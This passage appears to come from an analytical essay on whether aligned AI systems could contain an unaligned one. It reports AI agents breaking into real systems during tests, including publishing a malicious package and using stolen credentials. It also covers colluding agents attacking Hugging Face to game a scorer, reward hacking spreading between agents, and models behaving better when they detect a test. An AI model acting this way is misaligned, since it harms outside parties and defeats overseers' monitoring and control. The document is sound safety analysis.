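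The gap had widened by November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that the models had proposed 37,966 flaws as of November 2. Outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 to maintainers and marked 217 of those, about 4 percent, as fixed. A critical article by the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts nearly 12,000 new candidates since September and only 15 new repairs.

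These figures understate what defenders achieved. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that the public list covers only open-source programs and omits whatever companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a later, higher count of 629 confirmed open-source repairs at the end of November. Either repairs sped up sharply within four weeks or the two counts use different definitions. Even the higher figure is only 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic had disclosed.

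Organizations that control their own code do much better. Anthropic says it fixed 18,000 internal issues, and business customers used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws within three weeks. The delay seems to come mostly from the human work of checking a report, writing a repair that breaks nothing else, and getting users to install it.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, a flaw is closed once the defender finds it. But if AI lets each side find 90 out of 100 flaws and the defender has repaired only a tenth of its 90, the attacker can use about 82 flaws, compared with 9 if the defender had repaired all 90. Barak's essay includes a real example of slow repair. In 1996, researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems still used MD5 in 2020.

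So far, attackers have used only a small fraction of disclosed flaws. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) cites a VulnCheck researcher's count of 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, of which attackers are known to have used 1,363. Of 442 cataloged flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding, VulnCheck found two that attackers had used. These counts miss undetected attacks and don't measure how quickly attackers act after a disclosure.

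The evidence on speed is indirect. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report from November, cites a warning from Google that attackers now use AI to work backward from a security patch to the flaw it repairs. They can then attack computers that don't yet have the patch, so defenders have to install each patch before attackers can exploit the flaw. The attackers may also be AI systems acting on their own, like the OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

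Anthropic has responded by shortening the time it gives maintainers before it publishes a flaw, from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Zorz (2026) explains in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic did this because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected this kind of overlap to favor defenders, which it does if they repair the shared flaws promptly. Until a maintainer repairs a flaw, an attacker may already know about it.

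Faster repairs carry risks. Within about a week in November 2026, systems failed at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA). AI had recently helped find widespread flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch those flaws. The government and several of the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft traced its own failure partly to a hidden defect in a network fix, but didn't immediately explain what the fix was for. The link to security patches is fairly direct for the NSA, but it is only plausible for most of the others.

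Defenders have so much to repair that further accidents are likely. Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times. A security executive told the newspaper that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. The damage that defenders do to their own systems therefore counts against defense. An attacker might be able to cause outages by revealing many flaws at once, so that defenders rush out faulty repairs.

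Experts disagree about whether AI currently helps attackers or defenders more. Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said in The Straits Times that AI is more valuable to defenders.

Defenders can avoid some of the repair work by removing code they don't need. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes a project in which Claude examined 25 open-source programs for ways to reduce their attack surface, the parts an attacker can reach. The security researcher Halvar Flake called reducing attack surface the one thing that reliably works. In the illustration with several fronts, it reduces *k*, so it helps even against attack methods nobody has foreseen.

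### Against systems well above human ability

Project Glasswing shows what happens when both sides get much more of a familiar skill, which is the kind of change Garfinkel and Dafoe's scaling result covers. They note that technology can also shift the balance between attack and defense by changing how an existing form of conflict works or by creating a new one. A system far more capable than people might do both, and we can't use figures on browser flaws to predict how often attack would win in a form of conflict that doesn't exist yet.

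The defenders in Glasswing also had one of the best models at finding flaws, and its developer was on their side. Defenders lose this advantage if the tenth system is far more capable than the nine. Suppose the nine can recognize only 80 of a program's 100 flaws, however much they invest in searching, while the tenth can recognize all of them. The other 20 stay open, and the nine never reach the safe end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. Early access wouldn't solve this if the tenth were the model that defenders borrowed, because it could report thousands of real flaws and leave out a few to exploit later. People could check every flaw it reported and still not easily notice that some were missing.

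Software is also unusually easy to defend once a repair exists, because its owner can copy the new version to millions of machines and restore damaged files from a backup. Nobody can update human bodies or crops in this way. More capable AI might therefore make computers much safer while leaving biology in the stage where investment favors the attacker.

Greater ability could also help defenders, whose main obstacle in 2026 was the time people needed to check and repair flaws. Aligned systems that did this work reliably might close a flaw within hours of finding it. Anthropic expects that developers will eventually catch most flaws before they release a program, and it sees the danger in the period before then. The world can survive a bad period in computer security as long as the failures remain temporary. Greenblatt worries that a similar period in biology could kill most people before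 defenders caught up.

Commenting on the Observatory's proposals, Herd thought such defenses could work against AGI but not against a superintelligence that invents and plans at a truly superhuman level. He expected them to add months to years of safety, which might still be crucial. The Observatory regards the balance between attack and defense as uncertain.

Tyre suggests one way conflict between superintelligent systems could differ from past wars. A new weapon usually dominates until someone finds a countermeasure. A system that could foresee the whole sequence of weapons and countermeasures might skip the weapons that would soon be obsolete and build only one that has no affordable countermeasure. Nine aligned systems of similar ability could foresee the same sequence and prepare for it. If they were much less capable, they might not learn that the weapon was possible until the tenth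 system used it.

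## Whether alignment and capability go together

A tenth system is hardest for the other nine to contain when it is far more capable than they are. How likely this is depends partly on how alignment and capability are related, and people who discuss that relationship often treat several different claims as one.

One claim is that smarter systems tend to be better aligned, in which case the most capable of the ten is probably aligned. Another is that aligning a system reduces its capability, so a developer that skips the work gets ahead. Both could be true, since a smarter system may understand its instructions better while the training that makes it follow them still takes time and computing power. Some researchers also expect systems built in the same period to be aligned or unaligned together, in which case ten developers would rarely produce nine aligned systems and one unaligned one.

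### Whether smarter systems behave better

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that we can't rely on intelligence alone to produce good goals, but it leaves open whether smarter systems are usually better or worse aligned in practice.

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak treats safety and alignment as AI capabilities, which should improve like others as developers put more resources into them. He also expects customers to pay for them once AI systems do important work unsupervised. But he doesn't expect them to improve fast enough on their own. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, yet it took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometer traveled by a factor of about 100. AI developers don't have 50 years, and they have no measure of success as simple as whether a plane landed.

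Barak and Bostrom disagree less than it seems, because following an instruction takes both understanding and willingness. The logician Kurt Gödel claimed to have found a contradiction in the US Constitution that would permit a dictatorship. Barak wants AI systems that are smart enough to notice such a loophole and reasonable enough not to act on it. Greater intelligence helps a system notice the loophole, but researchers have to measure whether it also makes the system more reasonable.

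*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure whether alignment and capability go together. It combined the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary tests into one measure of capability, and checked how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100 percent would mean identical rankings, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to behave worse.

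| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes what people consider right and wrong | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Plays text adventures without harming others or seeking power | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's opinion back | −67% |

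For comparison, American students' mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two college entrance tests, correlate at about 82 percent. The ETHICS test therefore measured little besides general ability. More capable models knew more about morality, but they also flattered users more. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of ethical knowledge may track capability while tests of behavior may not, though they warn against assuming this of any test without checking it. The MACHIAVELLI scores differed little between models, so the −50 percent correlation describes a small effect.

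The models in that study were far weaker than today's, and developers have since worked specifically to reduce flattery. Newer evidence comes mainly from the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models. Its product lines are Sonnet, Opus and Mythos, roughly from least to most capable. Fable is the same model as Mythos with stronger safeguards against misuse, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains.

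Some comparisons suggest that ability and alignment rise together. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 was better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures but less aligned than the more capable Opus and Mythos models. Other comparisons don't fit this pattern. Anthropic had found Mythos 5 roughly level with Opus 4.8 in alignment and slightly behind the earlier Mythos Preview. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. Yet in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reported that the new model, the company's most capable so far, did slightly worse than Opus 5 on an automated audit of misaligned behavior, though better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5.

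NeuronFeed reports that Andon Labs, an outside testing company, had models run simulated businesses, and that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for the less capable Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the models were equally prone to collude. But one audit found little difference between the two models, and this result is a reason not to rely on that audit alone.

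These comparisons also involve only one company, so they are weak evidence about whether the most capable system among those of ten developers is likely to be the best aligned. Ten companies may differ much more in how they train their models than one company does from month to month.

### Better behavior or better test-taking

More capable models are also better at recognizing tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the figures for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, reviewers with access to the model's internal activity found signs that it took the situation for a test and that this affected a choice it made. Among earlier models, the figure was 32 percent for Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 36 percent for Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how much this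 awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

An experiment on Fable 5.2 suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on tasks with a tempting forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 appeared to behave much better than Opus 5.5, cheating about 10 percent of the time on average compared with about 30 percent. On one task where Fable 5.2 still cheated often, its cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent when peralice added a line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 57 and 53 percent.

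The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor even without the added line, so some of the improvement may be real. But it exploited flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. Anyone choosing which of ten systems to trust would have to consider that the most capable one may simply be the best at noticing when people are watching.

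### The break-ins during Anthropic's tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems. Each model was doing a security exercise that involved finding a secret on a fictional target's machine. The models were told they had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet.

Mythos 5 went furthest. It needed an email address, but signing up for one required a phone number, and it couldn't find any cryptocurrency to buy a number. It then got an address from a free disposable email service and used it to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked a password or similar credential, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

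Throughout, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic first accepted this as an honest mistake but later changed its mind. When its researchers showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, the copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. When the researchers edited the record to make the simulation less plausible, the model acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but mostly went ahead anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls these failings recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

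Capability doesn't explain the differences between the models. An internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 stopped its attack once it realized the target was real, although it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode. Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional target. It became much less likely to attack when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorized.

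Anthropic then built a similar exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time, but only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Mythos 5 and behaved better in this exercise. Anthropic attributes the improvement to changes in training, though it found no single cause of the original problem. Adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

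The incidents partly fit Barak's picture of bounded misalignment, in that Anthropic found no sign that any model had a goal beyond its task, hid what it had done or worked with other agents. But they also undermine the idea that a system with limited misalignment is easy to catch. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of behavior this severe. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claims about a simulation. Other monitors that block actions as they happen would have caught it.

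### How failures change as systems improve

A system that fails at random is easier to contain than one that fails in the same direction every time, because a takeover requires many steps that all serve one purpose. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind of failure grows as models improve. They had models attempt each task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

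error = bias² + variance.

A model's error consists of bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has high bias, while one that picks a different wrong answer each time has high variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error the model's *incoherence*.

On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, failures became more incoherent the longer models reasoned or acted. Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that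 they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, the unaligned tenth system is more likely to blunder than to carry out a secret plan over months. The nine aligned systems would also be inconsistent on long tasks, but monitors can reduce this problem by averaging repeated answers. Variance falls in proportion to the number of answers, so averaging 16 answers to the same question leaves a sixteenth of the variance. An attacker can average its plans in the same way, but it often can't undo an action and try again.

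However, incoherence is measured only as a share of error, and the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. The tasks also had correct answers, so training for a high score was nearly the same as training for what people wanted. Hägele and colleagues warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate as models become more capable, because a better learner comes closer to whatever its training rewards.

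Training that makes a model generally capable might also teach it to please whoever scores its work. A trick for one kind of programming problem earns reward only on that kind of problem, while working out what the grader wants could earn reward on every kind of task. If so, developers who vary their training to make a model more capable may also be encouraging it to put its grader's wishes ahead of its users'.

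Even if capable models misbehave less often, they may do more harm in total. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) represents expected harm as

*H* = ε × *r*^*t*,

where ε is how often a model misbehaves, *t* is time, and *r* is the factor by which the damage from each instance grows in each period. Suppose each generation misbehaves half as often as the last but can do three times as much damage. After five generations, misbehavior is 32 times rarer and expected harm is 243/32, or about 7.6 times, as great. Anthropic described its Mythos Preview model in similar terms in April 2026. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of part of that model's system card, the company considered it both its best-aligned model by a significant margin and probably its greatest alignment risk.

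### What alignment costs

Developers rarely publish the size of their alignment tax, but a few recent figures exist.

The cleanest evidence comes from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained several versions of a small language model, with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch. In one version, about 1 percent of the training text was invented documents in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and behave well. All the versions then received the same further training as chat assistants. Tice and colleagues tested them on thousands of scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model, trained without any added documents, chose the misaligned option 34 percent of the time on the main set of questions. The model trained with the documents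 about well-behaved AI chose it 9 percent of the time.

Adding the documents lowered the average score on seven tests of ability from 49 to 45 percent. Adding them only near the end of the initial training reduced the loss to about 2 points and kept most of the benefit. Scores for following instructions fell almost not at all, while scores on two tests of reasoning fell by up to 11 points. Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat the training, so they don't know how much of this is due to chance. The study also measures the loss of ability that comes with better answers to short questions, and making a much more capable agent behave well over many hours of work could reduce its ability more.

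Safeguards outside the model can also reduce its capability. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are identical except for their safeguards, so the difference between their scores directly measures the safeguards' effect. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer work, because safeguards against hacking interfered with unrelated tasks. These safeguards stop people from misusing the model but don't change its goals, so they matter for the separate case of an obedient system with a malicious operator.

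Anthropic has also deliberately given up capability. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that it limited Fable 5.2's progress in the skills that could most directly speed up AI research, such as making AI chips run more efficiently. In these areas, the model performs about as well as the older Opus 5.5. This may be the kind of restraint that sets a developer back most in a race, because those skills help it build the next model. The setback is smaller if the company keeps a better research model for its own use.

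Hidden limits on a model can also reduce trust, because a system that secretly underperforms on its developer's orders looks to the user much like an unaligned one. Anthropic earlier placed such limits on Fable 5's help with machine learning, but withdrew them after researchers objected. Breunig writes that people at the forefront of AI now have little trust in the company, and some users accuse newer Claude models of secretly sabotaging their projects.

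To compare such costs with a lead, it helps to express them as time. If a developer spends a fraction *f* of its computing power on alignment, and the power available to it doubles every *d* months, it falls behind by

*d* × log₂[1 / (1 − *f*)]

months. With a doubling time of six months, spending a fifth costs just under two months, and spending half costs six. A developer with a three-month lead could therefore afford the first but not the second. The formula ignores delays for testing, which add to the lag directly, and any loss of ability like the one Tice and colleagues measured.

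The alignment tax can also be negative. Mythos 5.1 outperformed Mythos 5 on most tests of ability and also did better on the audit. People prefer assistants that do as they ask, so developers would pay for much of alignment even if they cared only about sales. Customers are much less likely to pay for the removal of flaws they can't see. A careless developer might match its rivals on obedience in everyday work but save money by searching less for hidden goals. Its advantage would then be small in any one year but could matter if it compounded over decades.

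### Whether systems succeed or fail together

The ten-developer case assumes that aligned and unaligned systems will exist side by side. In 2020, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued that they probably won't, because advanced AI systems that exist at the same time will be very similar. He called this *homogeneity*.

He gave several reasons. Training the first advanced system will cost far more than running it, so its developer will run many copies instead of training a new system for each job. Most other organizations will rent or buy that system. Those that build their own, such as a rival government, will copy a proven method because a failed training run is very expensive. Developers will then use the first systems to help build the next ones, which will tend to inherit their alignment or lack of it. Reckless groups will build systems only once the technology is cheap, and by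 then their systems will be too far behind the best ones to be very dangerous.

If Hubinger is right, the alignment of the first advanced system is critical even if progress is slow and many companies take part. People would also get fewer warnings, because an unaligned system whose successor will share its goals can wait, while one that expects a successor with different goals may attack early and fail.

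One critic replied that using the same algorithms doesn't make systems equally aligned, because developers adapt the systems to different jobs with different data. Hubinger answered that a general system mostly learns which task to do from this later training, which doesn't change whether it is really trying to do the task. The critic also doubted that unaligned systems would share the same unwanted goals. Developers can also learn from mistakes and change their methods if a system is caught trying to deceive its owners or if researchers demonstrate the problem in a laboratory. Hubinger suspected that many organizations would keep copying a method even after it had shown safety problems.

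The critic still expected systems to be similarly aligned, because people would work to make them all safe. Shared success and shared failure can therefore have different causes, and a world could have one without being prone to the other.

The study by Tice and colleagues points to a possible common cause of failure, since most developers train their models on similar internet text, which includes many stories and articles about AI systems that turn against people. Before any training as an assistant, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45 percent of the time on the main set of questions. The rate was 31 percent for a version trained without most of the text about AI, 51 percent for one trained with extra documents about misbehaving AI, and 9 percent for one trained with extra documents about well-behaved AI. The documents about well-behaved AI also helped on questions about topics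 they didn't cover, where the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent.

Ten developers who all use ordinary internet text could therefore start with the same bias. But one of them could easily differ, since changing 1 percent of the text had a large effect in the study. After later training, though, the model with extra documents about misbehaving AI did better than the ordinary one, possibly because the examples made the bad behavior easier to train away. The models were small, and Tice and colleagues didn't use the kind of reinforcement learning that now shapes leading models.

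Other evidence is mixed. Studies of neural networks have found that, under some conditions, separately trained networks make more similar predictions as they get larger, and Hägele and colleagues cite work in which more capable language models make more similar errors. This is compatible with their own finding, which concerns how much one model varies between attempts. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and other companies disclosed break-ins by their models much like those by Anthropic's models. But two Anthropic models built within a few months of each other took harmful actions at rates of 80 and 30 percent in the same exercise. Similar methods seem to produce the same kinds of failure to very different degrees.

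### What shared failure means for universal alignment

How much this matters depends on how many aligned systems people need. If each of ten systems has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65 percent when the systems are independent, but only 10 percent when either all ten are aligned or none are. Shared failure therefore removes most of the benefit Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hoped for from a large population of AI systems.

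Now suppose alignment usually works, and each of the ten systems has a 90 percent chance of being aligned. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten are aligned is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If the systems are either all aligned or all unaligned, it is 90 percent. The table also includes a middle case, in which there is a 50 percent chance that the ten succeed or fail together and a 50 percent chance that they do so independently.

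| Aligned systems needed, out of ten | Independent | Middle case | One shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 35% | 62% | 90% |
| At least nine | 74% | 82% | 90% |
| At least eight | 93% | 91% | 90% |
| At least six | 99.8% | 95% | 90% |

If a single unaligned system is fatal, or the world can survive at most one failure in ten, it is better for the systems to be alike. Systems that fail independently become better once the world can survive two failures in ten, and much better if a bare majority of aligned systems is enough. Barak wants the aligned side to dominate completely, so he may have more reason to welcome similar systems than his trust in a majority suggests.

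Requiring every system to be aligned sets a very high standard if failures are independent. For a 90 percent chance that all ten are aligned, each developer needs about a 99 percent chance of success. With a hundred developers, each needs about 99.9 percent, and every new generation of models is another chance to fail. If all developers use the same alignment method and succeed or fail together, 90 percent is enough however many there are. But a careless developer that skips the method doesn't benefit from it. Hubinger argues that such developers will be far behind, so the aligned systems would have to contain only weaker ones. Their lead helps less where attack takes far fewer resources than defense.

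Governments could influence how alike the systems are. If they made every developer use one approved alignment method, alignment would be more likely to succeed in every system, and finding a flaw in one would be a reason to check the others, but a flaw that nobody found would be in all of them. If governments instead encouraged different methods and training data, more individual systems might fail, but the systems monitoring them would be less likely to have the same flaw.

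## Whether AI systems would act against other AI systems, and be allowed to

Even if the nine aligned systems don't share the tenth's flaw, they can't restrain it if they side with it or aren't allowed to act. Arguments for trusting an aligned majority mostly assume that the majority is willing and free to use its strength.

### Why AI systems might side with one another

Yudkowsky thinks people won't be able to play advanced AI systems off against one another. In *AGI Ruin*, he expects that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other and leave people out. They could make reliable promises by reasoning about one another's code, and people couldn't take part because they couldn't reason about the code well enough. In his example, one AI designs microscopic machines and another checks the designs for danger. The designer's hidden goal is to make staples, and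 the checker's is to make paperclips. The designer can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify that commitment, it has a reason to approve a dangerous design.

Kokotajlo similarly argues that AI systems will probably cooperate well enough that people can't keep control by exploiting their rivalries. He also sees a 50 to 90 percent chance that one AI and its copies will be far ahead when it matters, or at least that the leading systems will have such similar values that they won't seriously conflict.

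Such cooperation may be harder than it sounds. Even developers understand their neural networks poorly, so studying a rival's code may not show whether the rival will keep a promise. A system would also have to make sure that its partner hadn't hidden a copy of itself to break the agreement later. Small differences in training may lead to different goals, just as people with nearly identical genes want different things. And a system that proposes a plot, like an officer who proposes a coup, risks being reported by anyone it approaches. That risk may only delay a plot, though, because dictatorships tend to fall eventually despite it.

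Yudkowsky's example also depends on both systems being unaligned. A checker that wants what its operator wants would reject the design and report the offer, as the aligned American system does in *AI 2027*, because accepting would give away half of what it is supposed to protect. If the other nine systems are really aligned, the tenth has nobody to collude with, though it might still deceive them into helping. The nine may also behave well only under the conditions their developers tested, and developers have mostly tested systems one at a time.

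### Rules that many systems enforce

AI systems might also police one another. Tyre describes a possible "lattice" of systems that would all punish any member for breaking rules against destructive behavior. Even a system with no loyalty to people would support the lattice if it expected a rebellion to fail.

Suppose ten equally strong systems each hold one unit of resources. A rebellion succeeds if at least six join, and the rebels then share all ten units. If it fails, they lose everything. A system that expects only four others to rebel should help stop them, because it would lose its own unit by joining. If it expects six others to rebel, it should join them, because it would get about 1.4 units instead of nothing. Selfish systems may therefore keep the peace for years and then rebel together once their expectations change. Five aligned systems that would never rebel could prevent this,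 because only the other five could join a rebellion.

The arrangement works only if no system is much stronger than the others and no weapon is so fast that its user wins before the others respond. Members must be able to detect violations, agree on what counts as one, and accept losses to punish an attack on someone else. The rules must also protect people. Unaligned systems would clearly benefit from a rule against attacking one another, but they would enforce a rule against attacking people only if such attacks threatened them too, or if the aligned members were strong enough to insist on it.

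### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed evidence on collusion comes from an OpenAI test that went wrong in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files they sent one another.

On July 8, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular flaw, without contact with the others. But an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into through that flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another through an internal service they shared. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board.

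Most of them wanted to fool the software that scored the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the answers alone would have been enough. On July 11, agents found a way into Hugging Face, where they hoped to learn more about the scorer. About 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined.

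METR used AI to classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 joined to get access to the scorer or information about it, and 21 joined to help their peers or the group. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could only help others. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers that had little budget left.

The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. "However task impossible, peers doing it," one reasoned. "We should continue." One agent refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher about access to private data because it considered the plan manipulative, and the agent that had proposed it dropped it. The vetoing agent had itself found the way into Hugging Face. Agents could restrain one another on a particular point while continuing the attack.

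METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that actually alerted one. Some thought it wasn't their job, some saw no way to reach anyone, and some raised the alarm on the message board instead. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 percent chance of alerting someone, the chance that none would do so would have been 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about six in a million. Evidently, either the agents were far less likely than that to alert someone, or they tended to make the same decision.

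They were certainly alike, since about 95 percent were copies of one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. They were taking the same test and had run into the same obstacle, and an OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. The attack is therefore weak evidence about whether nine developers' systems would join a tenth developer's. It does suggest that an unaligned system could quickly recruit its own copies, and that a thousand copies of one model watching for trouble don't give a developer a thousand independent chances of a warning.

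The other 5 percent of the attackers, roughly 35, were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. This is slight evidence that different models from the same company can collude. None of these agents were aligned in the relevant sense, since they knowingly did what OpenAI didn't want, so the attack doesn't show that an aligned system would join an unaligned one. But a developer can believe a system is aligned enough to release and still have it join an attack like this.

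METR's investigation ran into a related problem. Three people had six days at OpenAI to study records often millions of words long, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found that Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was examining. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer then suggested that the first had made the behavior sound too worrying, because the other agents on the board had approved it. METR noticed no lies, but it isn't confident that it would have. A monitor can therefore weaken oversight without being part of a plot, if it finds the suspect's reasons persuasive.

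### How cheating spreads

Agents may also follow one another into bad behavior without planning it together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade using tricks to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could see what their teammates had submitted and, usually, whether an automated check had accepted it.

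In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 94 percent cheated after seeing that the check had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when a later line in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Vaid suggests two explanations, which may both be right: agents take acceptance as permission, and they learn a method that works from the record.

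The experiment most relevant to an aligned majority used networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did, and left the other 191 to decide for themselves. The record did not show that the check had accepted the cheat. When the honest agents stayed silent, 11 percent of the 191 cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30 percent did three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, only 12 percent were cheating by that later round. The honest agents outnumbered the planted cheater 64 to 1, yet their example alone did not stop the spread, while their warnings greatly reduced it.

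The timing of warnings also mattered. In a smaller experiment, after one warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record didn't label the cheat, but 82 percent did if the record showed that the check had accepted the cheat. In another, where one of six teammates cheated and the record had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. This resembles the lattice example, in which a system's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Systems that enforce rules would have to object early and visibly, before a violation looks normal.

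The effect may not last. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. But when a new agent took over with only written notes, the cheating rates were 39 and 32 percent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents given a second problem followed the rule.

These results also come mainly from copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the only model used in 14 of the 17 experiments. Other OpenAI models showed the same pattern, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. That is encouraging for restraint between different developers' systems, although Claude was reporting a problem with its task, as instructed, rather than informing on the teammate. The difference between developers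 may not hold for every model or setting. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

Vaid's most hopeful result came when a copy of gpt-5.6-luna reviewed submissions. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, although the same model had readily copied cheats in another role, so being copies of one model didn't by itself make the reviewer lenient. The rejections were less effective as a deterrent, since 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated anyway.

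### Shielding another system from shutdown

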